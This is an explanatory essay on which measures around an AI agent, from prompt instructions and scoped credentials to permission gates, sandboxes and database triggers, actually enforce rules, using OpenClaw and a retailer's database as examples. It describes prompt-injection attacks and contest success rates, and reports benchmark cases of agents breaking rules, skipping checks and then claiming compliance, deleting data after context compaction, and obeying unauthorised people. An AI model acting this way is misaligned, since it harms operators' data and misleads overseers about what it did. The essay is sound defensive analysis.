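# What Counts as a Control Over an AI Agent, and What Is Only Configuration

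## Agents, operators and the places where a rule can be set

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. With the right tool, for example, an agent can delete a record from a database, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition and applies it to anything from a chat assistant that runs code to groups of agents that hand work to one another.

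The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and chooses its instructions, tools and permissions. In a company, the operator is usually not the model's developer, and often not the user who types the requests. On a home computer, one person may be both operator and user. Operators limit agents by telling the model what not to do, by choosing permissions and other settings, and by placing checks between the model and the systems it acts on. There is no agreement on which of these measures count as controls.

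OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, is a convenient example because its maintainers document how it works in detail and have reworded their description of its limits more than once. A user installs it on a computer and instructs it through chat services such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) attributes its popularity largely to its ease of use out of the box, in particular its access to local files and systems, links to messaging platforms, long-term memory and third-party add-ons.

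### One request, from the message to the database

Suppose a retailer connects an agent to its order database, and an engineer sends the agent a message asking it to remove last month's test orders. The company has a rule that the agent must never delete production data, the live records the business runs on.

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* traces the steps a message goes through before it reaches the model. An adapter for the chat service converts the message into a standard form with a sender, a body and any attachments. A central process, the Gateway, assigns it to an agent and a session. The Gateway handles each session's messages one at a time so that two messages cannot corrupt the session's state. The software then builds the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation and carries the operator's instructions.

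OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists what goes into the system prompt: the available tools, the working directory, whether a sandbox is on, and files that the operator can write, such as AGENTS.md. By default, OpenClaw inserts at most 20,000 characters of each file and marks any cut. A sub-agent, which the first agent starts to do part of the job, receives only AGENTS.md from these files. A rule may therefore be missing from the prompt if it is in the part of a file that is cut or, for a sub-agent, in any file other than AGENTS.md.

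All the software described so far is part of the harness, the ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model proposes. A tool call is a structured request to act. Here it names a database tool and gives a deletion statement for it to run. The model has only produced text, and the harness has not yet acted on it, so no orders have been deleted. This is an enforcement point, a place where software can stop a proposed action without relying on the model.

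If the harness goes ahead, it sends the database the statement and a credential, which is a secret, such as a password or access token, that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do. The credential need not be in the model's input, and OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises operators to keep secrets out of prompts. The credential usually belongs to the agent, not the person who wrote the message, so OpenClaw warns that if several people can message one agent, each can direct its use of the same permissions.

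The database checks the credential, runs or refuses the statement, and returns a result. It receives no record of the conversation. A deletion the engineer asked for arrives in the same form and from the same account as one the model got wrong. The harness then passes the result back to the model as text, the model proposes the next step, and the loop continues until the task ends.

In this loop, the model may make a mistake, such as mistaking a live table for a test table, or it may act on a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions for an email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. In the retailer's case, the text could be in a customer's comment on an order, so the attacker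 would not need access to the agent.

How often this works depends on the model and the attacker. OpenClaw cites a 2026 crowdsourced contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone was at least as high. The same page lists published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defence they face. Later models may resist better, but an operator cannot assume that every attack will fail.

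### Six places for one rule

The retailer can write "never delete production data" into this path at six places.

The easiest rule to set is an instruction, a sentence in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md. Anyone who can edit that text can change the rule, including the agent itself if it has write access to the file. An instruction is advisory, because if the model ignores it, nothing else stops the tool call.

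A developer can instead put a check in the agent's own code, such as a few lines in the database tool that refuse any deletion on the production server. Anyone who maintains or extends the code can change the check. In OpenClaw this includes plugin developers, because plugins run inside the Gateway process and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells operators to treat them as trusted code. If the model ignores the rule and tries a deletion, the tool returns an error. Any other tool that can reach the same database needs its own check. OpenClaw has used such a check to protect its own configuration. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the tool that let the model edit that configuration refused to change the settings that govern command approval. The maintainers have since removed the tool's ability to write configuration.

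The permission on the credential takes effect at the other end of the path, in the database. The database administrator gives the agent an account that can read every table but delete only from the test tables. This is a scoped permission, a setting that limits a credential or a tool to certain actions or resources. Only someone with administrative rights over the accounts can widen it. If the model proposes the deletion, the database returns a permission error, whichever tool sent the statement, as long as the agent cannot obtain a more powerful credential.

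Before the tool call leaves the harness, it can pass through a gate, a check that allows, refuses or escalates it. Docker's *Permissions* sets out a typical order in which deny rules apply first, then allow rules, and then the session's safety mode for any call that matches neither. In OpenClaw, an operator can deny all of one server's tools whose names begin with "delete", and a denial always overrides a permission. If the model ignores the retailer's rule, the gate refuses the call or escalates it to a person, and the statement never reaches the database. But a gate that matches only names can miss a deletion sent through a general query tool. The operator can change the gate's rules, and an OpenClaw agent can also request changes to its own configuration. According to OpenClaw, a run with full access gets permitted changes without an approval prompt, while a restricted run needs a human's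 approval.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a software container, where the agent's commands can access only chosen files and network addresses. It restricts where commands run and does not check each call. The retailer's sandbox would have no network route to the production database and no file containing its password. The operator or the administrator of the machine can change these limits. A model that ignores the rule can still issue the command, but the command cannot connect to the production database. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that the sandbox enforces the same file and network restrictions whether commands run automatically or wait for approval. A sandbox covers only what runs inside it, and according to OpenClaw, the Gateway process and any tool that the operator exempts run outside it.

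The database itself is the last place on the path where a rule can be set. Its administrator can add a trigger, a small program that rejects deletions from the production tables no matter which account sends them, so the rule applies to engineers and scripts as well as the agent. Only someone with administrator access can remove the trigger. If the model attempts a deletion despite the rule, the deletion fails even if the gate didn't block it and the credential permitted it.

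The further a check sits from the model, the less information it has. An instruction can mention "production data" and rely on the model to recognise it. A database works with table names and accounts, so somebody must translate the rule into those terms, and the database will enforce any mistake in the translation. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic measures, such as sandboxes and limits on network access, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag attacks, which lower the attacker's success rate but cannot guarantee that an attack will fail. It classes both kinds of measure, and the training of the model, as "controls".

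### OpenClaw's advisory guardrails and its hard enforcement

In the documentation that shipped with release 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's *System prompt* described the safety guardrails in the prompt as advisory, saying that they "guide model behavior but do not enforce policy". For "hard enforcement" it referred operators to four other mechanisms. Tool policy lists which tools are permitted or forbidden. Exec approvals require a person to approve a shell command, or check it against a list, before it runs. Sandboxing confines the command, and channel allowlists determine who can reach the agent through a chat service.

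The passage ended with "operators can disable these by design", but it is unclear what "these" refers to. The nearest candidates are the four mechanisms, which would make the enforced part of the system optional. The maintainers may have meant the guardrails in the prompt, and a September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt* adopted that reading. It still called the guardrails "advisory, not enforcement", but now said that operators could disable "prompt guardrails".

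Neither statement is in the current English text. OpenClaw's *System prompt* had new wording by 12 October, which was still there on 25 November 2026: "Risk is enforced at runtime, not in prompt prose." The same four mechanisms now "decide what runs or needs confirmation", and the prompt instructs the agent to do the requested work and leave those decisions to them.

The September prompt contained a short reminder against power-seeking and bypassing oversight. Its successor instructs the model to treat a requested action as authorised if a tool for it is available, and does not ask the model to refuse in advance, warn or seek extra permission. A section headed "Care" remains, and by late November it included an instruction not to bypass restrictions. OpenClaw adds that this guidance "does not change permissions or guarantee model behavior". In effect, the maintainers now rely less on the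 first of the six places to restrict the agent and more on the later ones.

Whether the later places can enforce a rule depends on how the operator configures them. OpenClaw's *Security* advertises "conservative defaults", whereas IMDA warns of "limited built-in security controls". Both descriptions can be true because the defaults mostly restrict who can reach the agent. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and on most chat services an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The defaults put fewer limits on what the agent may do for a sender it accepts. The sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, and shell commands on the host run without an approval prompt, a default that OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls "intentional UX" for a setup with a single trusted operator.

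On such an installation, the retailer's rule would depend on the instruction, the credential and the database. With default settings, OpenClaw's own mechanisms would not stop an accepted sender's session from running a shell command that deletes production data, although the software that could stop the command is already installed on the machine.

This leaves three questions about the word "control". Is an instruction a control if it probably prevents some deletions but cannot stop one that the model makes by mistake? Is a sandbox setting a control if it protects the database at one value but not at another? And is a measure a control if the operator can switch it off?

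## Three meanings of control

Security standards, computer security research and financial auditing set different requirements for a control, so they disagree about which measures around an agent count as controls. Five measures at the retailer from the earlier example illustrate this disagreement. The retailer writes "never delete production data" into the agent's system prompt. It gives the agent a read-only token, a credential that lets the agent read the order database but not change it. It logs every tool call and backs up the orders each night. It has also installed a gate meant to refuse deletions, but nobody has tested the gate by sending it one.

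### Any measure adopted against a risk

Security standards use "control" in the broad sense. *Security control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines security controls as the "safeguards or countermeasures" that somebody prescribes for a system or an organisation in order to keep the system and its information confidential, intact and available. A measure meets this definition because of its purpose, so it counts even if it fails or acts only after the harm occurs.

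The entry lists several other wordings, the shortest being "a protection measure for a system". NIST's *security control and privacy control* gives an even wider definition, taken from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. It covers policies, guidelines and organisational structures, which can be of an "administrative, technical, management, or legal nature".

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls in this sense. It has entries for written policy, staff training, event logging, contingency planning (including backups), penetration testing and the assessment of other controls. Its use is mandatory for US federal information systems.

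Two of the entries bear directly on agents. One is AC-6, least privilege, which limits "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to the access their assigned tasks require, according to the copy of the catalogue in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. An agent with a database account is such a process, and giving a read-only token to an agent that only reports on orders applies least privilege. The entry is still in release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, which NIST last modified in May 2026 according to *access control*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme.

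CM-6, the NIST control on configuration settings, requires an organisation to choose and document settings in the "most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", put them in place, record and approve any exceptions, and monitor changes (*CM-6 Configuration Settings*). NIST's explanation, given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-6*, includes account and file permissions among these settings.

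In NIST's usage, managing configuration settings is therefore itself a control, CM-6, and the value of any one setting is only a product of that work. An operator who leaves OpenClaw's sandbox off because that is the default has a setting but has carried out none of the four duties. An operator who turns the sandbox on, approves the tools that run outside it and watches for changes has applied the control.

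Practitioners sort controls in the broad sense by when they act. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, defines preventive controls as those meant to prevent errors or fraud, and detective controls as those meant to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. Security practice adds corrective controls, which limit or repair the damage. The retailer's instruction, token and gate are preventive. The log is detective only if somebody reads it. NIST has separate entries for logging events and for reviewing the records. The backup is corrective, but it works only when somebody restores the orders from it.

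A second way to sort controls is by what carries them out. NIST's *security controls* preserves an older formula, "management, operational, and technical controls". In common shorthand, a control is technical if hardware or software performs it, and administrative if it works through policy and procedure. An instruction to a model fits neither category well. It sits inside the software and takes effect while the system runs, as a technical control does, but like a staff policy, it works only if its recipient complies. A staff policy is usually backed by a penalty, since an employee who ignores it may lose the job, but a system prompt has no equivalent.

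All five of the retailer's measures are controls in the broad sense. The untested gate counted as one even before anyone installed it, because NIST asks whether an organisation has implemented its selected controls or has a plan to implement them.

The trouble with this definition is that it also admits measures that stop nothing. If the retailer replaced the read-only token with an administrator's password, it could still truthfully report four controls against the loss of production data, even though only a gate that may not work could then stop a mistaken deletion from reaching the database. NIST addresses this by treating effectiveness as a separate matter. A control is effective to the extent that it is "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". This works for a reader who also gets the assessment, but a customer or a board member often sees only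 the list of controls, which doesn't show which of them could stop an agent.

### The reference monitor

The narrow sense comes from a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms protect a computer from outsiders, but not from a user who has legitimate access and can write programs to attack it from within. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that a panel of specialists had concluded that the defence had to be in whatever runs the programs, and had to limit each program to the data and other programs that its user may reach. An agent is in much the same position as such a user, because it has legitimate access and composes its own commands.

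Anderson's model has subjects, such as users and programs, and objects, such as files and devices. A table, the access matrix, has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell holds the permitted kinds of access. In the retailer's matrix, the cell for the agent and the production orders would contain "read" and nothing else. A reference monitor is the idea that something checks every attempted access against this matrix. Anderson calls the hardware and software that does the checking the reference validation mechanism, and sets three requirements for it:

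- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and it must be possible to establish that the analysis is complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the mechanism works in every case.

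Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple reference check. But a program had to call the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have met the other requirements, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it, so it was not tamperproof. An agent's harness can also fail to invoke its check every time, for example if it checks calls to the database tool but not shell commands that reach the same database.

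Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned such requirements into general design rules. It calls one of them complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also applies to remembered decisions. A harness breaks the rule if it checks a person's approval of a command once, stores it, and keeps using it after that person has lost the right to approve.

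Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to base access on permission, so that anything nobody has considered is forbidden. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the retailer's gate has a list of forbidden tools, and a developer adds a tool called "purge_orders" that is not on it. The gate allows the tool, and in normal use nobody notices. If the gate has a list of permitted tools instead, it refuses the new tool, and the developer finds out the same day.

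Neither work reserves the word "control" for mechanisms of this kind. Anderson also writes of procedural controls, and Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles are not absolute rules and work best as warnings. Calling only such mechanisms controls is stricter than their usage, but the appeal is obvious in the case of agents, because the test is whether a rule is still enforced when the model doesn't follow it.

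The written instruction in the prompt falls outside Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection, because no software compares the model's tool calls with it. They called measures like this mistake-prevention features, and thought it wrong to claim any security for a system that had nothing else.

The read-only token does better, although the mechanism is the database's permission check and the token only identifies the agent's row in the matrix. The database checks every statement, and the agent cannot alter that check without administrative rights. The size requirement is harder to meet, because a modern database server is far larger than GCOS III and no operator will analyse all of it. Few products that operators use would pass. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice,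 while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Anyone who applies the narrow sense in practice has to relax the third requirement and accept testing in place of proof.

The untested gate might meet every requirement, but nobody knows whether it does. Anderson says a secure system needs certification, which includes demonstrating that the system as built matches its design, and this hasn't been done for the gate. The log and the backup don't meet the requirements because neither blocks anything.

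In Anderson's model, a mechanism can be tamperproof even if an operator can change its rules. An external authority decides what each user may do, and the mechanism has to resist the users and programs it checks. An administrator who widens the agent's permissions changes the matrix but leaves the mechanism intact. A gate is not tamperproof if the agent can rewrite its rules without a person's approval.

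The narrow sense excludes measures that reduce harm, including the only ones that help when an agent misuses access it is supposed to have. Suppose the engineer's agent has permission to delete test orders and deletes the wrong month's orders. A perfect reference monitor would allow this, because the agent is permitted to delete from that table. The log would show what happened, and the backup would restore the orders. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing only on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

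They also considered whether reliably recording a breach could replace preventing it. Their comparison was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They thought the idea worked poorly for computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it. This objection applies to a log the agent can edit, but much less to one on a machine the agent cannot reach.

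In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson describes the reference monitor as one of several elements that together make up the security part of a system. His design assumes that the system knows who its users are, that somebody protects the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. NIST likewise lists "Reference Monitor" (AC-25) as one control among hundreds in SP 800-53.

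### What an auditor would accept

An auditor starts from a control objective, which AS 2201 defines as a specific target for judging whether controls are effective. The standard covers financial reporting, where the target is usually that no material error gets into the accounts unnoticed. For the retailer, a comparable target would be that no agent session deletes a row from the production tables.

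The auditor then examines two properties. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet the objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control operates as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. A control can have one property without the other. A gate that matches only tool names has a deficiency in design, even if it does exactly what its author intended. If the gate's rules are right but the harness never loads them, the deficiency is in operation.

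NIST's method for assessing controls is close to this. It checks whether a control produces the desired outcome, as well as whether it is implemented and operating correctly. The draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) opens by stating that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

Under AS 2201, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works just by asking the staff, or infer that it is effective because no errors have turned up. If the retailer has lost no orders in six months, the gate may have refused every deletion, or the agent may never have tried one. Anderson had made a similar point about testers who try to break into a system. If they fail, he wrote, all anyone can say is that the system's security is unknown.

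In the third sense, a measure is a control only once somebody has shown that it has both properties. For the retailer, this definition gives different results from the other two, and they are not always stricter.

The instruction might pass. AS 2201 says a control "does not necessarily have to operate without any deviation to be considered effective", because internal control gives reasonable assurance, not certainty. If trials showed that the model nearly always obeyed, and the retailer's objective were to keep accidental deletions rare, an auditor could reasonably accept the instruction as part of the evidence. If the objective were that the agent never deletes production data, the same trials would show that the instruction does not meet it. The requirement of competence and authority is also hard to apply to a model, because it was written for people. The closest substitute is the model's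 record on the task.

The read-only token passes if someone tries to delete a record with it and the database blocks the attempt. The log can pass as a detective control if a person reviews it soon enough to act, since AS 2201 calls for detection "on a timely basis". The backup fits neither of the standard's two categories, preventive and detective controls, although the retailer can easily test whether it restores the orders. The gate may be well designed, but nobody can justify calling it effective without testing its operation.

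The difficulty with this meaning is that it makes the label depend on evidence. If two retailers ran identical gates and only one had tested its gate, only that retailer would have a control. Its gate would become a control on the day of the test and might stop being one when an update to the harness made the test out of date, even if the gate behaved the same throughout and only the retailer's knowledge of it changed.

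AS 2201 avoids this result by defining a deficiency as a fault in "the design or operation of a control". A control that fails is therefore still a control, and evidence is needed only to determine whether it is effective. This usage is better, but the stricter one is useful when somebody must decide whether to give an agent access to production data, because they have no good reason to rely on an untested gate.

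### Five questions for any measure

Keeping "control" for the broad sense and adding a narrower term, "enforcing control", can settle arguments over the label. An enforcing control stops a forbidden action whether or not the model complies. This definition keeps the core requirement of the reference monitor but does not require a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. Claims that a control is effective still need separate evidence.

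In this usage, an instruction is a control but never an enforcing one, however often the model follows it. A sandbox setting is an enforcing control when its value blocks the forbidden action; otherwise it is only configuration. A measure can still qualify if it can be turned off, but it matters a great deal who can turn it off.

Five questions bring out what the label leaves open:

1. **What is the rule?** It has to be specific enough for somebody to recognise a breach. "Production data" needs a list of tables.
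2. **What stops a breach?** The answer should name the software that refuses the action when the model attempts it. If there is none, the measure is advisory, or it acts only afterwards.
3. **Who can alter it?** Saltzer and Schroeder show how far this question reaches. To learn whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, one must ask whether he has access, then whether he can change the list of people who have access, then whether he can change who may change that list. For an agent, the same chain has to include the agent.
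4. **Which routes does it cover?** This is complete mediation as a question, and it applies to every tool that reaches the same data.
5. **What evidence shows that it works?** A description of the design is not enough, and neither is a period without incidents.

The rule in the retailer's case is that the agent must not delete rows from the production tables. The other four answers differ for each measure.

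| Measure | What stops a breach | Who can alter it | Routes it covers | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing, if the model ignores it | Anyone who can edit the prompt files, perhaps including the agent | All, but only as advice | Trials of how often the model obeys |
| Read-only token | The database's permission check | The database administrator | Statements sent with that token | A test deletion that the database refuses |
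| Activity log | Nothing; a reader may find the breach later | Anyone with write access to the log | Calls that pass through the harness | Test calls that appear in the log and reach a reviewer |
| Backup | Nothing; the retailer can restore lost orders | Anyone who can delete or overwrite the copies | Losses from any cause, except of orders newer than the last copy | A trial restoration |
| Untested gate | The gate, if it works | The operator, and the agent if it can change the configuration | Calls that pass through the harness and match the gate's rules | A test deletion that the gate refuses; the retailer has none yet |

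The answers for one measure can depend on the others. The token protects the orders only while the agent cannot get a stronger credential, and the backup is safe only if none of the agent's credentials can delete it. If one can, a single mistake could delete both the orders and the backup.

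## Instructions to the model

When the retailer writes "never delete production data" into the system prompt, it adds four words to the model's input. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token, based on all the text in its input. The rule's only effect is to make the model less likely to write a command that deletes production data.

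In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) treat each run of an agent as a path, a sequence of steps such as model calls and tool calls. The same agent can take different paths through the same task. They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent, P is its path so far, s is the step it proposes next, and Σ is what the organisation knows about its other agents. The function returns the probability that s would break the rule, and a separate component uses the result to block the step, ask a person or let it through. A prompt is not a policy in this sense. It makes paths that break fewer rules more likely, but it does not evaluate or block proposed steps.

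Suppose the retailer's agent would attempt a production deletion in five of every 100 clean-up jobs without the rule, and in one of every 100 with it. The rule prevents four attempts, but in the remaining job the deletion reaches the harness in the same form as it would have without the rule. Kaptein and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiments. Only measurement can show how much an instruction changes the probability of an attempt.

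Telling a model to run a check before it acts relies on what Kaptein and colleagues call voluntary compliance, because the agent can skip the check. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) observed this in *HANDBOOK.md*, which gave agents office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. One handbook forbade asking an insurer to approve a treatment if the patient's laboratory result was more than six months old, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

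Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for a well-known deletion of a production database. She says it appeals to operators because they can attempt any rule just by writing a prompt, whereas security software needs someone to express the rule in a formal language and install a mechanism that checks it. One of her examples is a prompt that tells an agent, in the same sentence, never to share personal data and to use markdown formatting. Both rules have the same protection, although breaking the first could have legal consequences and breaking the second hardly matters. Baracaldo does not object to using such instructions as guidance, only to treating them as enforcement.

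### How an instruction fails

A model can be given a rule and still get the facts wrong. Another handbook in the tests by Panavas and colleagues required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found an approval for a $7,500 item, looked up who had posted it, and found that it was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Partway through its reasoning, the model concluded that the analyst's account belonged to the finance controller. It cleared the item and told the real controller that every large item had approval.

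Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) put an organisation's general rules into the system prompt but withheld the details needed to apply them to particular cases. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122, which is still about four in ten. The retailer's rule has the same weakness if nothing in the model's input identifies the production tables. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to keep instructions specific and concise because the model then follows them more consistently. However, it describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration".

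Even a model that understands a rule may break it when the rule stands in the way of the task. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which the system prompt sets ethical, legal or safety limits and the user's message sets a performance target that conflicts with them. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the result and one that only makes it attractive. A panel of other models judged whether each violation was intentional. In the updated version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, and they warn that the rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

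*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varied where the rule appears. The study placed 12 open models in simulated organisations and gave them tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, so the correct course was to stop and report back. Either the user stated the rule in the request, or the task pointed to an internal document that contained it. The study also ran every task with added persistence, where the harness told the agent to keep going until the work was done and sent it back up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent broke the rule, for four of the models and the average of all 12.

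| Model | Rule from the user | Same, with persistence | Rule in a document | Same, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9 | 15.5 | 64.9 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 12.4 | 66.0 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 4.7 | 8.5 | 32.2 | 43.6 |

The user's rule is closer to an operator's instruction than the document's rule is, though neither was in the system prompt. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. With persistence, the document's rule had appeared in the agent's input before it first used a work tool in 98.3% of violations, and in 87 of the 98 violations that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Persistence is itself a set of instructions, and many operators include something similar so that agents don't give up too early. Half of the tasks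 that went wrong only with persistence did so before the harness had sent any reminders, so the opening text was enough in those cases.

In a fifth of the judged violations, the agent's stated reasons included an assumption that the tool would block a wrong action. The instruction in OpenClaw's current prompt to leave such decisions to the runtime may encourage this assumption. The assumption would often be false on a default installation, where shell commands run without approval.

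An instruction can also drop out of the model's input. When a session grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user who had told her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until she said so. This worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and, in her words, "it lost my original instruction".

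*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the case in 100 sessions. After compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the rule. Restating the rule in the next message reduced the number to 13. *Governance Decay* (2026) found a sharper difference across several models. They never broke the rule in the 90 cases where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary omitted it. In a test on one model, putting the rule back into the same summary cut violations from 60% to zero.

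Evidence from real coding sessions is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents broke 7 of 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 rules that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to refute the experiments. But if agents break about a fifth of the rules they still have, better summaries will solve only part of the problem. Agents can also lose details of the rules without compaction, as Panavas and colleagues found over long runs in the handbook tests, where the input never overflowed.

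In a prompt injection, the operator's rule and the attacker's text both reach the model as words in its input, and nothing outside the model decides which one it follows. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, a network company, Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the report on the contest that OpenClaw cites, records 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants, with at least one against each of the 13 models. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

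### Obedience on 99.9% of occasions

Suppose the retailer finds a model that obeys its rule on 99.9% of the occasions when it might break it. If the occasions are independent, the chance of obedience on all of 1,000 occasions is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If the model obeys 99.99% of the time, the chance falls to about 10%. Bringing it below 1% takes about 99.999% obedience. An occasion is a point at which the model might propose a forbidden deletion, not just any tool call. An agent that cleans up databases all day may therefore reach 1,000 occasions in a week, while one that seldom works with the production tables may take years.

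Independence is a strong assumption, because breaches tend to cluster. If a summary drops the rule, for instance, the model lacks it for the rest of the session. In an extreme case, the 1,000 occasions fall into 100 sessions of ten, and the model breaks the rule all ten times in one session out of 1,000. The average is still one breach per 1,000 occasions, but the chance of any breach is now 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Clustering makes sessions with breaches rarer but more destructive, which matters a great deal if the retailer can restore one deleted table but not ten.

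Breaches can also cluster in particular situations. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. A model with such a weakness could handle thousands of ordinary requests without a breach, then fail on the first request of the wrong kind and on most later ones of that kind. An attacker who finds the weakness can send that kind of request every time.

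Lee and colleagues' results also vary by type of rule. Without persistence, the 12 models broke none of the user's rules against weakening security settings but 13.7% of those against leaking data, although the tasks also differed in structure. For rules against destructive actions, the type closest to the retailer's, the rate was 2.7% without persistence and 9.2% with it. All these tasks put the rule in conflict with the goal, so the figures apply only to such conflicts, and the retailer would also need to know how often they arise.

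Runs of the same scenario are not independent, so a record without violations is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. Li and colleagues therefore count Claude Opus 4.7's record as 40 scenarios rather than 80 runs. With no violations in 40 scenarios, the model could still fail in up to 8.8% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. None of these tests is large enough to show that any model obeys 99.9% of the time.

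### The case for relying on the model

The difference between models is also a reason to choose the model carefully. In tests by Lee and colleagues, with the same document rules and the same added pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in nine tasks out of ten and GLM 5.3 in one out of 100. An operator who switched from gpt-oss-120b to GLM 5.3 would prevent most of these breaches without writing any checks.

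OpenClaw now calls model choice "your first and cheapest layer" against prompt injection, and describes its recommended models as a meaningful mitigation, "not just a soft guardrail". But adaptive attackers still get through, and smaller and older models are much easier to steer, so it tells operators to keep hard enforcement for anything whose consequences they would not accept "on a bad day".

Training seems to be improving compliance, though unevenly. When Panavas and colleagues first released their benchmark in June 2026, the best model met every requirement in 21.9% of trials. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 36.2%. A trial can fail because of unfinished work as well as broken rules, so the score does not measure obedience alone, but many of the missed requirements were approvals, holds and limits on scope. Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that the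 violation rate had fallen in five product families and risen in four.

Others do not count the model as a safeguard at all. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who write that "the model is never the control". Baracaldo takes a middle position, accepting that training can narrow a model's security gap and recommending the better-trained model. But she says that no known method closes the gap, so the model is only one layer of defence, however good it is.

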